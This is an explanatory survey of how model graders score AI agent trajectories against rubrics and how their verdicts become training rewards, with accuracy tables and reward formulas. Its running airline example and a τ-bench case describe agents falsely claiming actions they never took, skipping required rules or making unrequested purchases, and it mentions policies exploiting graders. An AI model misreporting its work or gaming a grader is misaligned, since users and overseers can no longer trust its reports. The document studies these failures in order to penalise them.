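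Two practising bankers opened the agent's files and independently judged whether each of the 2,464 criteria was met, agreeing on 92.1% of them. A senior reviewer then settled the disagreements and corrected other labels where necessary. In the final labels, 66.3% of the criteria are met.

The four graders differ mainly in the evidence they use:

- AutoRubric reads the full trajectory, including every tool call and reply, but can't open the finished files.
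- Archipelago compares the file system before and after the attempt, converts the changed documents to text, and grades from that.
- Agent-as-a-Judge finds and reads files by following a workflow that its designers fixed in advance.
- Gandalf, which Dücker and colleagues built, is an agent that works inside the environment and decides for itself which files to open and which calculations to run. It works on a copy of the files and its tools can't change the environment's data, so it can't alter what it grades. In the banking test it could also read the trajectory.

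### From counts to measures

Using Gemini 3 Flash as its model, Gandalf produced these verdicts, averaged over three runs and rounded:

| | Bankers' final label: met | Bankers' final label: unmet |
|---|---|---|
| Gandalf: met | 1,522 | 115 |
| Gandalf: unmet | 111 | 716 |
| Total | 1,633 | 831 |

Raw agreement is the share of verdicts that match the labels, here (1,522 + 716) / 2,464, or 90.8%. The 115 cases in the top right are false credit, 13.8% of the 831 unmet criteria. The 111 in the bottom left are false rejections, 6.8% of the 1,633 met criteria.

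Raw agreement can look impressive for a useless grader. A program that answered "met" every time, without opening a file, would be right on 1,633 of the 2,464 criteria, or 66.3%. It would also give every attempt full marks. Two other measures expose it. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each side kept its own proportion of "met" verdicts but assigned them at random. The bankers' labels are 66.3% met and Gandalf's verdicts are 66.4% met, so $p_e$ is 0.663 × 0.664 + 0.337 × 0.336, or about 0.553. With that value, kappa is 0.79.

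F1 on unmet criteria ignores the correct "met" verdicts altogether:

$$F_1=\frac{2U}{2U+C+R}$$

The score is $U/(U+C+R)$, where $U$ is the number of criteria correctly marked unmet, $C$ the number of false credits and $R$ the number of false rejections. Gandalf scores 1,432 / (1,432 + 115 + 111), or 0.864. A grader that never marks anything unmet has $U=0$ and scores 0.

The next table gives all five measures for several graders. Dücker and colleagues report F1 and the counts or differences in counts, and the other measures can be calculated from these.

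| Grader | Raw agreement | Kappa | False credit | False rejection | F1 on unmet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf with Gemini 3 Flash | 90.8% | 0.79 | 13.8% | 6.8% | 0.86 |
| Gandalf with GPT-6.1-Sol | 88.3% | 0.76 | 2.7% | 16.3% | 0.85 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge with Gemini 3 Flash | 81.5% | 0.57 | 35.6% | 9.7% | 0.70 |
| Always "met" | 66.3% | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0 |

The first two rows have almost the same F1, but the graders behave very differently. With GPT-6.1-Sol, Gandalf rarely credits bad work and rejects about one good result in six. With Gemini 3 Flash, its mistakes are split evenly between crediting bad work and rejecting good work. A developer who worries about rewarding bad work might prefer GPT-6.1-Sol, but couldn't see this difference from F1 alone.

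Gandalf matched the final labels on 90.8% of criteria, and the two bankers agreed with each other on 92.1%, with a kappa of 0.82. These similar rates don't show that Gandalf is nearly as good as a banker, because the bankers were compared with each other, and either could be wrong, while Gandalf was compared with the final labels. If the reviewer sided with each banker in half of the disagreements and changed nothing else, each banker would match the final labels about 96% of the time.

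### Which checks go wrong

Dücker and colleagues sorted the criteria by what a grader has to do to check them. The table gives each grader's percentage of wrong verdicts, with Gemini 3 Flash as the model throughout.

| Kind of check | Criteria | Gandalf | Archipelago | AutoRubric | Agent-as-a-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculate a figure | 522 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 11.8 | 19.3 |
| Inspect layout and style | 406 | 16.1 | 16.2 | 17.0 | 25.0 |
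| Match a figure to its source | 399 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 11.8 |
| Confirm that required parts exist | 322 | 4.9 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 13.6 |
| Trace a value between sheets or files | 227 | 15.4 | 14.5 | 14.1 | 28.8 |
| Check titles and labels | 223 | 9.0 | 10.3 | 9.7 | 16.0 |
| Check disclosures and written claims | 129 | 10.3 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 14.5 |
| Check dates and sequence | 123 | 7.0 | 14.1 | 11.1 | 12.2 |
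| Apply accounting conventions | 113 | 10.9 | 13.0 | 16.2 | 23.9 |
| All | 2,464 | 9.2 | 10.3 | 11.1 | 18.5 |

Among the best three graders, the error rate depends more on the kind of check than on the choice of grader. All three get about one verdict in twenty wrong when they match a figure to its source, but about one in six or seven when they inspect a layout or trace a value from one file to another. A rubric with many layout criteria will therefore produce noisier scores than you would expect from the 9.2% average. Gandalf opened the files in their original format but still did slightly worse at tracing than AutoRubric, which never opened them.

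The differences between graders were larger on a second set, OpenClaw, which has 396 criteria for personal-assistant tasks such as sending messages and managing a calendar. Much of the result in these tasks is a change in an application's state, as in the airline example.

| Grader | Wrong verdicts, banking | Wrong verdicts, assistant tasks | Cost of one pass, banking | Cost of one pass, assistant tasks |
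|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | 9.2% | 5.3% | $9.81 | $7.68 |
| Archipelago | 10.3% | 21.8% | $46.73 | $1.53 |
| AutoRubric | 11.1% | 7.6% | $80.92 | $1.43 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 18.5% | 19.8% | $53.25 | $12.12 |

Archipelago's error rate doubled, and nearly all the new mistakes were false rejections. It rejected about 80 of the 160 criteria that the agent had met, probably because a sent message or a new calendar entry may leave no trace in the files Archipelago compares.

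AutoRubric, which also has no access to the environment, did much better because the trajectory records each call to the messaging or calendar tool and the tool's reply. It came close to Gandalf at less than a fifth of the price, and there is too little data to show that the two differ in either kind of mistake. For the airline's email criterion, a full trajectory might be almost as good as access to the mail server.

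F1 can't show which of the two sets is harder, because a grader that always answered "unmet" would have an F1 of 0.75 on the assistant set, where 59.6% of criteria are unmet, and 0.50 on the banking set.

### Costs, null results and an interested party

Grading a trajectory can cost more than producing it. The 24 banking attempts cost $14.36 in model fees. One AutoRubric pass over them cost 5.6 times as much, because AutoRubric resends the whole trajectory to the model for every criterion. When the researchers tried AutoRubric with the more expensive GPT-5.4, grading a single task cost $189, and they stopped the run.

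Gandalf saves money by grading about half a rubric in one session, so it doesn't reopen the same files for each criterion. Reducing the batch from 64 criteria to 16 raised F1 slightly, from 0.858 to 0.880, and raised the cost from $9.87 to $25.72. With 4 criteria per session, F1 was 0.870 and the cost was $71.85.

Dücker and colleagues designed Gandalf on the principles that a grader should choose its own steps, work in the agent's environment, and receive written guidance about the field. They tested parts of the last two by removing the environment's special data tools, the guidance, or both. F1 stayed between 0.873 and 0.881, so neither the tools nor the guidance clearly improved it. With the guidance, Gandalf marked about 2 percentage points more criteria as unmet, which caught more bad work but also rejected more good work.

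Gandalf could open the agent's files in all four versions, so this doesn't show that access to the environment is useless. The data tools may have been redundant because the agent had already saved much of the market data it looked up, and many criteria state the expected figure. Guidance and tools could matter more where a rubric omits such details.

All seven researchers work at Handshake AI, the company behind Gandalf. They chose the competitors, ran the comparison and own the assistant dataset, which they haven't released. They gave only Gandalf the banking guidance, but the guidance didn't affect F1, which suggests it isn't why Gandalf won. But they did release the banking data and include a comparison that doesn't favor their product. RewardKit, a separate grader that also works inside the environment, matched Gandalf's F1 on banking with three of four models, came within 0.012 with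 the fourth, and cost 24% to 44% less. The evidence is therefore stronger for graders that work inside the environment than for Gandalf in particular.

The dataset also has only one attempt per task, and the researchers didn't train an agent with any of the graders. Their results measure how often a verdict is wrong, but not how much the mistakes would matter in training.

### Fixed rules and model graders

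Many agent benchmarks grade with fixed rules instead of a model, for example by comparing the agent's answer with a stored one. These rules can be too rigid. Lù and colleagues had six experts label 1,302 web trajectories, from four agents and five benchmarks, as successes or failures. A second annotator relabelled part of the set and agreed with the original labels on 89.3% of that part. The benchmarks' own rules missed 44% of the trajectories the experts had labelled successes.

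In one task, the agent had to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. It answered in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park, and the rule rejected this because it required the exact text "Acadia National Park". Such mistakes don't affect all agents equally. On the WebArena benchmark, the rules gave a success rate of 29.5% to an agent based on Qwen2.5-VL and 25.6% to one based on GPT-4o. The experts ranked the GPT-4o agent higher, at 42.3% compared with 33.3% for the Qwen2.5-VL agent.

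The 12 model graders recognized more of the successes than the rules did, but none had a precision (the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded) above 70%. At least 30% of the attempts each grader accepted had therefore failed, compared with 16% for the rules. The graders were especially poor at detecting unwanted side effects, such as purchases the user hadn't asked for. The experts agreed with about 7% of the side effects reported by a grader based on GPT-4o mini.

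Those graders ran on models from 2024 and early 2025, and graders on newer models do better. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected 931 phone trajectories with human labels and tested six grading methods on five models. The best combination of method and model was right 90.9% of the time, while pairs of human annotators agreed on 88.4% before discussing their differences. Some of the improvement may come from phone tasks being easier to judge than web tasks. Judging one attempt as a success or failure is also easier than choosing between two similar ones, where the best grader in Plan-RewardBench was right only about 70% of the time.

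The simplest method, which gave the grader the task, the list of actions and a sample of screenshots, worked best. More screenshots didn't always help. At about the same cost, GPT-5-mini was right 91.2% of the time with 16 fairly clear screenshots and 86.6% with 192 tiny ones. Wang, Gu and colleagues found that one model's mistakes were mostly false rejections and another's mostly false credit. Developers therefore can't raise the pass mark on the assumption that model graders are lenient.

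### Inducing rubrics that give less false credit

A developer who has some attempts with known outcomes can use them to improve the grader's instructions. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, do this with a method called RubricForge:

1. Start with a general rubric and have the grader judge a few labelled trajectories.
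2. Show a language model the cases the grader got wrong, with their true outcomes, and have it rewrite the rubric. It must describe evidence visible in a trajectory, such as a tool error, without mentioning the outcome label.
3. Test the new rubric on separate labelled trajectories and keep it if it does at least as well as the best one so far.
4. Repeat, then freeze the best rubric and use it on new tasks.

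On τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, one of the resulting criteria requires the agent to fulfil the request and get the user's explicit confirmation. Quinn and colleagues tested the new rubric on 62 trajectories, 52 of which had failed. It gave false credit to 6 of the failures, compared with 9 for the general rubric.

The paper describes this as about half as often, but the reduction is one third and comes from three trajectories. On WebShop, the simulated online shop, false credit fell only from 23 to 22 of 47 failures. The three τ-bench cases are still instructive because they resemble rollout C. In one, the booking tool returned a message that the payment amount didn't add up, but the agent told the customer that the flight was booked. The new rubric led the grader to fail this attempt, although the first criterion it cited was about verifying the customer's identity, not the payment.

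The grader was weak with either rubric. It recognized just 2 of the 10 successful attempts, and its kappa rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Answering "fail" every time would have been right on 83.9% of the trajectories, compared with 77.4% for the new rubric. Quinn and colleagues used one 7-billion-parameter model as both agent and grader. The method may work better with a stronger model, but they haven't tested one.

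They argue that false credit matters more than false rejection, because false credit can put a broken agent into use while false rejection only leads to a retry. That is reasonable when deciding whether to release an agent. It is less clearly right for training, where a grader that rejects eight of every ten successes leaves the policy few good examples to learn from.

### Small models as graders

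Reinforcement learning needs a verdict on every criterion for every rollout, so the grader's size strongly affects how much compute training takes. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that small models often contain better judgements than their written verdicts show. Before a language model writes anything, it converts its input into long lists of numbers called hidden states. Xie and colleagues trained a probe, here a linear classifier, to predict from these numbers whether an answer met a criterion, and left the language model unchanged.

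The graders were tested on science questions and then used to train a policy with GRPO. Macro-F1 is the average of F1 on met criteria and F1 on unmet criteria. The policy's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets, and it was 0.232 before training.

| Grader | Macro-F1 on fixed answers | Score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
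| Qwen3-4B, probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Qwen3-8B, probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| Qwen3-8B, written verdict | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The 1.7B model's written verdicts had a macro-F1 of only 0.443, which the probe nearly doubled. When used as a reward, the 1.7B probe produced a better policy than the 8B model's written verdicts and took 2.3 hours of grading time instead of 25. The whole training run sped up much less, from 11.2 hours to 8.9, because grading calls ran in parallel and grading was only part of the work.

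The probe that was most accurate on fixed answers trained the worst policy. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave many of the policy's answers nearly the same extreme score, so GRPO had little difference to learn from. A developer choosing a grader for training should therefore also check how much its scores vary within a group of rollouts. The grader's accuracy can also change as the policy learns to exploit it, and a later section covers this.

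GPT-4o supplied the labels for training and testing the probes and also scored the finished policies, so the experiment mainly shows that a small model can imitate GPT-4o with little compute. Some human evidence supports the result. In a blind comparison on 100 questions, the researchers preferred the answer from the policy trained with the 1.7B probe to the untrained policy's answer 72 times. But these were single written answers, and a probe that reads only the text of an answer would still credit rollout C's claim about the email.

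### Agreement is not correctness

Suppose three different models grade rollout C from its final message, and all three wrongly credit the email. Their agreement is 100%, and their kappa on a larger set could be close to 1. Graders that lack the same evidence or had similar training tend to make the same mistakes. A majority vote removes mistakes that differ between graders but keeps the shared ones, including when the vote is used to label a test set. *AJ-Bench* labeled 27 of its search trajectories by a vote among six models, so a grader could lose points on those for being right when most of the six were wrong.

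People can also make the same mistakes. If both bankers look only at the numbers displayed in a spreadsheet, they may agree that a financial model works even though someone typed in the totals by hand. Agreement with expert labels is the best measure available for most criteria that need judgement, but it can't be more trustworthy than the labels.

### Checking a grader before using it

A developer can check a grader with a modest amount of expert time:

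1. **Sample.** Take trajectories from the policy that the grader will score, and spread them over many tasks, since mistakes within one attempt are often related. Choose criteria at random from those the grader marked met and, separately, from those it marked unmet, so that both kinds of mistake can show up.
2. **Label twice.** Have two people who know the work judge each criterion independently, without seeing the grader's verdict. Give them the trajectory and access to the final state, even if the grader has less.
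3. **Adjudicate.** Have a third person settle the disagreements and recheck some of the verdicts on which the first two agreed. If they disagreed because the criterion is vague, rewrite it.
4. **Report errors by type of criterion.** Give false credit and false rejection separately for each type, such as results, conduct and the truth of the final message, along with the number of labels behind each rate.

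The two samples need to be scaled up to the full set before anyone calculates a rate. Suppose a grader judges 10,000 criteria, marking 9,000 met and 1,000 unmet. The reviewers check 200 of each and find 10 mistakes among the "met" verdicts and 40 among the "unmet" ones.

| Grader's verdict | Criteria | Mistakes in the sample | Estimated mistakes overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 9,000 | 10 of 200 (5%) | 450 false credits |
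| Unmet | 1,000 | 40 of 200 (20%) | 200 false rejections |

The grader is wrong on only 6.5% of criteria overall. But of the roughly 1,250 criteria that are really unmet, it marked about 450 as "met" and 800 as "unmet", so its false-credit rate is about 36%. That figure is rough because it relies on finding 10 mistakes in a sample of 200 "met" verdicts. The true error rate among "met" verdicts could plausibly be from about 3% to 9%, which would put the false-credit rate between roughly 23% and 50%. To narrow that range, the reviewers should spend their remaining time checking more "met" verdicts.

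## Turning criterion verdicts into rewards, pairs and filters

To train on a grader's verdicts, a developer has to convert them into a form the training method accepts. GRPO requires a number for each rollout or step, DPO requires pairs, and supervised fine-tuning requires a selection of trajectories to imitate. The same verdicts can train opposite behaviors, depending on the rule for combining the criteria.

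### Combining the criteria

The weighted share of criteria met also works with penalties. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, give the usual formula:

$$S=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the grader's score for criterion $i$, from 0 to 1, and the weight $w_i$ is negative for things the agent shouldn't do. The denominator sums only the positive weights, so a perfect attempt scores 1. If the airline rubric also had a criterion with weight −3 for claiming an action that never happened, C's score would fall from 5/8 to 2/8, below D's 3/8.

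A gate, like Ye and colleagues' safety term, is harsher because one broken rule makes the whole score 0. An all-or-nothing score gives 1 to a perfect rollout and 0 to any other. The table shows each rollout's score under these scoring rules, with its GRPO advantage in brackets.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 1.00 (+1.39) | 0.75 (+0.28) | 0.625 (−0.28) | 0.375 (−1.39) |
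| Penalty of 3 for a false claim | 1.00 (+1.36) | 0.75 (+0.52) | 0.25 (−1.15) | 0.375 (−0.73) |
| Gate on truthful reporting | 1.00 (+1.24) | 0.75 (+0.58) | 0 (−1.40) | 0.375 (−0.41) |
| Gates on truthful reporting and fare rules | 1.00 (+1.61) | 0 (−0.84) | 0 (−0.84) | 0.375 (+0.08) |
| All or nothing | 1 (+1.73) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.58) |

Under the weighted sum, training discourages C only slightly. The gate on truthful reporting makes C the most discouraged of the four.

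But the gate also raises B's advantage, because lowering C's score lowers the group's average. B is the only rollout that skipped the fare rules, and the four advantages sum to zero, so the other three add up to the negative of B's. If the rollouts have about equal weight, that sum is the net push towards reading the rules. The honesty gate therefore roughly doubles the pressure to skip them, from 0.28 to 0.58. A second gate, on the fare rules, reverses that pressure, but it also slightly reinforces D, which did nothing for the customer.

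All-or-nothing scoring discourages all three flawed rollouts here only because another rollout was perfect. With 19 criteria, the median in Mehta and colleagues' rubrics, an agent that meets each one independently 80% of the time produces a perfect rollout about once in 70 tries. A group of eight would contain a perfect rollout only 11% of the time, and the other groups would provide no training signal for GRPO.

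### A gate in training

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, trained agents with a gate. They had a large model, Qwen3-235B, invent 15,096 tasks, each with its own set of tools, and a smaller model simulate the tools and the user. Each task's rubric lists subgoals, questions the agent has to ask the user, and forbidden actions, such as rebooting a system during a database repair. The reward for a trajectory $\tau$ is

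$$R(\tau)=g(\tau)\cdot\frac{n(\tau)+u(\tau)}{2}$$

where $n$ is the share of subgoals the agent completed and $u$ is the share of required questions it asked. The gate $g$ is 0 if the agent took any forbidden action and 1 otherwise. An idle agent breaks no rule but still earns 0, because the gate only multiplies points the agent has earned elsewhere.

On τ²-bench, this training raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 15.0% to 34.5% on airline tasks, from 8.8% to 38.2% on telecom and from 32.5% to 57.2% on retail. These gains are large, and the benchmark measures them by checking the final state of a separate environment. But the gains are weak evidence of the gate's effect, because Lyu and colleagues' main comparisons vary the training data, not the reward. When they removed the need to ask the user for hidden details, the three scores were only 22.0%, 28.9% and 35.3%, so the design of the tasks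 explains much of the improvement.

Lyu and colleagues don't compare their rubric with outcome reward alone. That baseline would be hard to build here because the simulated tools retain their earlier replies but have no real database that a program could check.

### Criteria that depend on each other

Sometimes an agent should get credit for meeting one criterion only if it also meets another. The airline agent read the rules but confirmed a change it never made. It still scored 0.5 under the weighted sum, partly for an email that misled the customer.

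Lv and colleagues address this with a method called GEAR. Before training, a language model marks which criteria in each rubric depend on which others. GEAR then replaces each score $p_i$ in the weighted sum with a discounted score:

$$q_i=p_i\prod_{j\in \mathrm{Pa}(i)}\big[q_j+(1-q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big]$$

$\mathrm{Pa}(i)$ is the set of criteria that criterion $i$ depends on, and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of criterion $i$'s credit that remains if criterion $j$ fails. Lv and colleagues set $\lambda_{ji}$ to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when criterion $i$ applies only in the situation that $j$ describes. If moving the booking is a strong prerequisite for the email, the email's 2 points fall to 0.4, and the misleading attempt's score drops from 0.5 to 0.3, below D.

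They tested this by training two models with GRPO on rubrics for medical conversations, long-form writing and legal reasoning. The table gives the average score across the three benchmarks.

| How the criteria combine | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Gate at every dependency | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Weighted sum, with the dependencies written into the criteria | 69.9 | 70.4 |
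| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Gating did worse than ignoring the dependencies between criteria. Lv and colleagues suggest that gates remove valid credit when the grader is unreliable, because wrongly failing one prerequisite also removes the credit for every criterion that depends on it. Their grader during training was an 8-billion-parameter model, so the result is mostly evidence against gates on criteria that need judgement.

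The third row may be the most useful to a developer. Just rewording the criteria, for example to "A confirmation email went out after the booking moved", achieved more than half of GEAR's gain.

GEAR also removes a lot of credit that answers deserve. In an automatic check, it kept on average only 27% of a dependent criterion's score even when the prerequisite was met, and in a smaller set with human labels it kept 65%. Some of its benefit might come from giving dependent criteria less weight in general. Choosing the right dependencies still matters, because a version with randomly rewired dependencies scored 55.8 on the medical benchmark, slightly below the weighted sum's 56.7. All these tasks asked for single written answers with no pass-or-fail check, so they provide no comparison with outcome reward and no direct evidence about agents.

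### A process score beside the test result

For software repair, a program can run the tests, and the developer can add a rubric score to the result. In *Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a model grader reads the bug report, the agent's whole trajectory and the final patch, then gives seven scores from 0 to 1. A fixed weighted average combines these into one process score. The quality of the fix accounts for 15% of the weight, and how the agent checked its own work accounts for the rest. The largest single weight is on whether the agent's tests were relevant to the reported bug.

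Two instructions to the grader keep this from becoming a second, less accurate outcome check:

- The grader can see the official tests and a reference patch, but may use them only to judge the agent's own tests. It must not mark down a fix for being different from the reference.
- It penalizes the agent's response to an error, such as ignoring a failed test, but not the error itself. Agents produce many harmless errors while exploring.

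Training with the process score raised the base model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, from 61.4% to 69.7% on SWE-bench Verified. Most of this 8.3-point gain probably came from something other than the process score. When Peng and colleagues combined outcome reward with imitation of a larger model's token probabilities, the same base model reached 69.3%, which they describe as matching outcome reward with a better sampling method. That method draws up to 16 attempts at a problem and trains on eight of them, aiming for three to five successes, so that fewer groups are wasted. Against this fair and strong baseline, the process score seems to add less than half a point, or about two problems out of 500.

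A process score is more useful when every attempt in a group fails, because it can still distinguish between them. But GRPO can exaggerate the differences. If four failed attempts get process scores of 0.48, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.52, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. That spread is larger than the gap between passes and failures in the airline group. Skipping the division by the standard deviation would keep small differences small.

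A developer also has to decide how much the process score should count. In the airline task, suppose the reward is the outcome (0 or 1) plus 0.3 times a conduct score that gives the fare rules a weight of 2 and truthful reporting a weight of 1. The totals are 1.3 for A, 1.1 for B, 0.2 for C and 0.3 for D. This is arguably the best order for the four, and no failure can outscore a success. But B's advantage is now +0.78, so training reinforces skipping the rules more strongly than it did with the plain weighted sum. To weaken this effect, the developer would have to increase the weight on conduct or stop giving every step in a rollout the same advantage.

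### Moving credit to the steps behind each verdict

Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, take the second option. They trained agents on AppWorld, a simulated environment where an agent writes code to operate nine everyday apps. Their training never uses AppWorld's own tests. For each group of six rollouts:

1. GPT-5.4 proposes criteria from the task and from each rollout, then merges them into one list.
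2. It marks each criterion as passed, failed or not applicable for each rollout, and names the steps responsible.
3. The method drops every criterion that no rollout failed, since it can't separate them.
4. If a rollout passes $p$ of the remaining criteria and fails $f$, its reward is $R=(p-f)/(p+f)$. GRPO converts the rewards into an advantage $A$ for each rollout.

DRACO then redistributes $A$ among the steps. If $p_j$ of the passed criteria and $f_j$ of the failed ones cite step $j$, the quality of that step is $Q_j=p_j/(p_j+f_j)$. A step that no criterion cites gets the average quality of the cited steps. The weight $w_j$ is $Q_j$ if the rollout's advantage is zero or positive, and $1-Q_j$ if it is negative. The advantage for each token in the step is

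$$a_j=A\cdot\frac{N\,w_j}{n_j\sum_k w_k}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of tokens in the step and $N$ is the number in all steps together. The total push on the rollout stays the same, and a step doesn't gain influence by being long.

If the four original criteria count equally, the rewards for the airline group are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. The next table assumes that the steps within each rollout are equally long and that the grader cites the right steps.

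| Step | Same advantage for every step | After redistribution |
|---|---|---|
| A reads the fare rules | +1.51 | +1.51 |
| B moves the booking without reading them | +0.30 | +0.18 |
| C reads the fare rules | −0.90 | 0 |
| C falsely claims the email went out | −0.90 | −2.71 |
| D reads the fare rules | −0.90 | 0 |
| D makes the failing call (each of six times) | −0.90 | −1.21 |
| D admits that it gave up | −0.90 | 0 |

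The net push on reading the rules rises from −0.30 to +1.51, and training no longer penalizes D's honesty. B's shortcut still gets a small positive push because redistribution can't change the sign of a rollout's advantage.

With Qwen3.6-27B, the method produced these success rates, in percent. Only AppWorld tasks appeared in training.

| Training reward | AppWorld, standard test | AppWorld, unfamiliar apps | τ-bench, banking |
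|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 69.4 | 49.7 | 15.8 |
| AppWorld's own tests (outcome reward) | 80.0 | 59.9 | 17.6 |
| Fixed rubric | 81.1 | 60.5 | 19.4 |
| Fixed rubric and step credit | 81.9 | 59.4 | 18.7 |
| New rubric for each group | 82.1 | 59.3 | 19.7 |
| New rubric and step credit (DRACO) | 85.3 | 61.5 | 20.4 |

DRACO scores 5.3 points higher than outcome reward on the standard test, a difference of about nine of its 168 tasks. Gandhi and colleagues averaged several checkpoints and evaluation runs, but they didn't repeat the training, so chance differences between training runs could account for part of the lead. Training on random rewards reached 74.0%, which shows that some improvement over the base model doesn't require a useful signal.

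The outcome baseline is only partly fair. It used the same model, tasks and settings as DRACO, but it gave every step of a rollout the same advantage, while DRACO had step credit and a frontier model's detailed reading of each attempt. Without step credit, the fixed rubric led outcome reward by only 1.1 points. Gandhi and colleagues also cite results on an older model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, from SALT, a method that derives step credit from outcomes. SALT reached 66.2% on the standard test, compared with DRACO's 62.9%. DRACO is therefore most useful where no outcome check exists, and there is less reason to replace a good outcome check with it.

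The effect of step credit also depends on the rubric. Adding step credit to the fixed rubric improved results slightly on the standard test but worsened them on the other two, perhaps because general criteria don't point to particular steps. Gandhi and colleagues didn't check whether the grader attributed failures to the right steps.

The grader cost $1,607 for 100 training steps. Using the policy as its own grader cut this to $316 and still gave a score of 81.1% on the standard test, slightly higher than with outcome reward.

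### Step rewards without a model grader

*TRCA* avoids the cost of grading with a model by using one only to write the rubric. Before training, GPT-5.6 Sol writes 15 yes-or-no checks for each benchmark. Five detect useful new information, five progress on the task and five invalid actions. Programs then fill in the checks with details of each task, such as the object to heat, and apply them to every step.

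Let $e_t$, $x_t$ and $v_t$ be the shares of the information, progress and invalidity checks that step $t$ triggers. Let $e'_t$ and $x'_t$ count only the checks that no earlier step in the attempt has triggered. The reward for the step is

$$r_t=(1-\lambda)\,(b_e e_t+b_x x_t-b_v v_t)+\lambda\,(b_e e'_t+b_x x'_t)$$

where the constants $b$ set how much each category counts, and $\lambda$ is 0.8. If $b_e$ is 1, triggering one of the five information checks for the first time earns 0.2, and triggering it again earns 0.04. Useful repetition still earns a little, but an agent gains much more by making progress.

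*TRCA* adds these rewards to the final outcome and takes their discounted sum from each step to the end of the attempt. It compares each sum with the sums for other steps taken in similar states, then adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage. If every attempt in a group fails, the ordinary advantage is zero and only the step rewards provide a training signal. This was common early in training. In a sample of attempts by Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, 96.5% failed and 85.6% of groups had no successes.

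The table compares success rates, in percent, for policies built on the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO: outcome only, same credit for every step | 77.9 | 71.4 | 83.3 | 75.0 |
| GiGPO: outcome only, compares steps in similar states | 86.7 | 65.0 | 90.8 | 72.8 |
| GraphGPO: outcome only, links states into a graph | 91.7 | 75.5 | 93.3 | 80.3 |
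| TRCA: outcome and step rewards | 92.0 | 78.4 | 94.5 | 83.8 |

TRCA beats GRPO by 7 to 14 points, but this gap overstates what the rubric adds because GRPO doesn't assign credit to individual steps. GiGPO is a better baseline because TRCA groups steps the same way. TRCA beats it by 4 to 5 points on ALFWorld and 11 to 13 on WebShop. GraphGPO comes close to TRCA's scores using outcomes alone. TRCA's leads over GraphGPO on ALFWorld, 0.3 and 1.2 points, are smaller than the variation between training runs, so its lead of about 3 points on WebShop is more convincing.

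These checks work because household and shopping simulators report clearly what each action did. It would be harder to write a program that checks whether a paragraph in a legal search was useful new information.

### Selecting pairs and demonstrations

Rubric scores can also determine which trajectories become training examples. *ADARUBRIC* (Ding, 2026) has a language model write a rubric for each type of task, usually with five dimensions such as choosing the right tool or recovering from errors. A model scores every step from 1 to 5 on each dimension and reports its confidence that the step is relevant to that dimension. The method combines these into a score for each dimension, $\bar{s}_j$, and a weighted total, $S$.

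A high total can hide a serious weakness. In Ding's example, an attempt scores 5 for searching, 5 for extracting information and 1 for reasoning. If reasoning has a weight of 0.3, the total is 3.8, which passes a threshold of 3.5. The method therefore also sets a minimum for each dimension, and a minimum of 3 for reasoning rejects the attempt. It then pairs trajectories whose totals differ by at least a chosen margin:

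$$S(\tau_{\text{chosen}})-S(\tau_{\text{rejected}})\ge\delta_{\min}$$

Ding claims to prove that no threshold on the total could have the same effect. That isn't quite right when scores are capped at 5, since a threshold of 4 would also reject the example. However, this stricter threshold would also reject an attempt that scored 3.9 on every criterion.

Two details of the published procedure deserve attention from anyone who copies it:

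- Both members of a pair have to pass the filter, so the rejected trajectory is also fairly good. With a minimum on every criterion, only A would survive from the airline group and there would be no pairs at all. To teach the agent not to lie about emails, a developer should filter only the chosen trajectories and keep attempts like C as rejected ones.
- The default formula multiplies each step's score by the grader's confidence but doesn't divide by the total confidence. If only two of ten equally weighted steps concern error recovery, and both earn a 5 with full confidence, that dimension still scores just 1. A minimum of 3 would reject an agent that recovered perfectly.

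Ding trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on pairs from different sources. The benchmarks cover web tasks (WebArena), chains of tool calls (ToolBench), and work with code, operating systems and databases (AgentBench). The figures are percentages of tasks completed.

| Training | WebArena | ToolBench | AgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3 | 18.4 | 15.2 |
| Imitation of successful attempts | 16.7 | 23.1 | 20.1 |
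| DPO, random pairs | 17.4 | 24.8 | 21.3 |
| DPO, pairs scored by Prometheus | 21.0 | 29.3 | 26.4 |
| DPO, pairs scored by ADARUBRIC | 27.8 | 37.8 | 34.1 |

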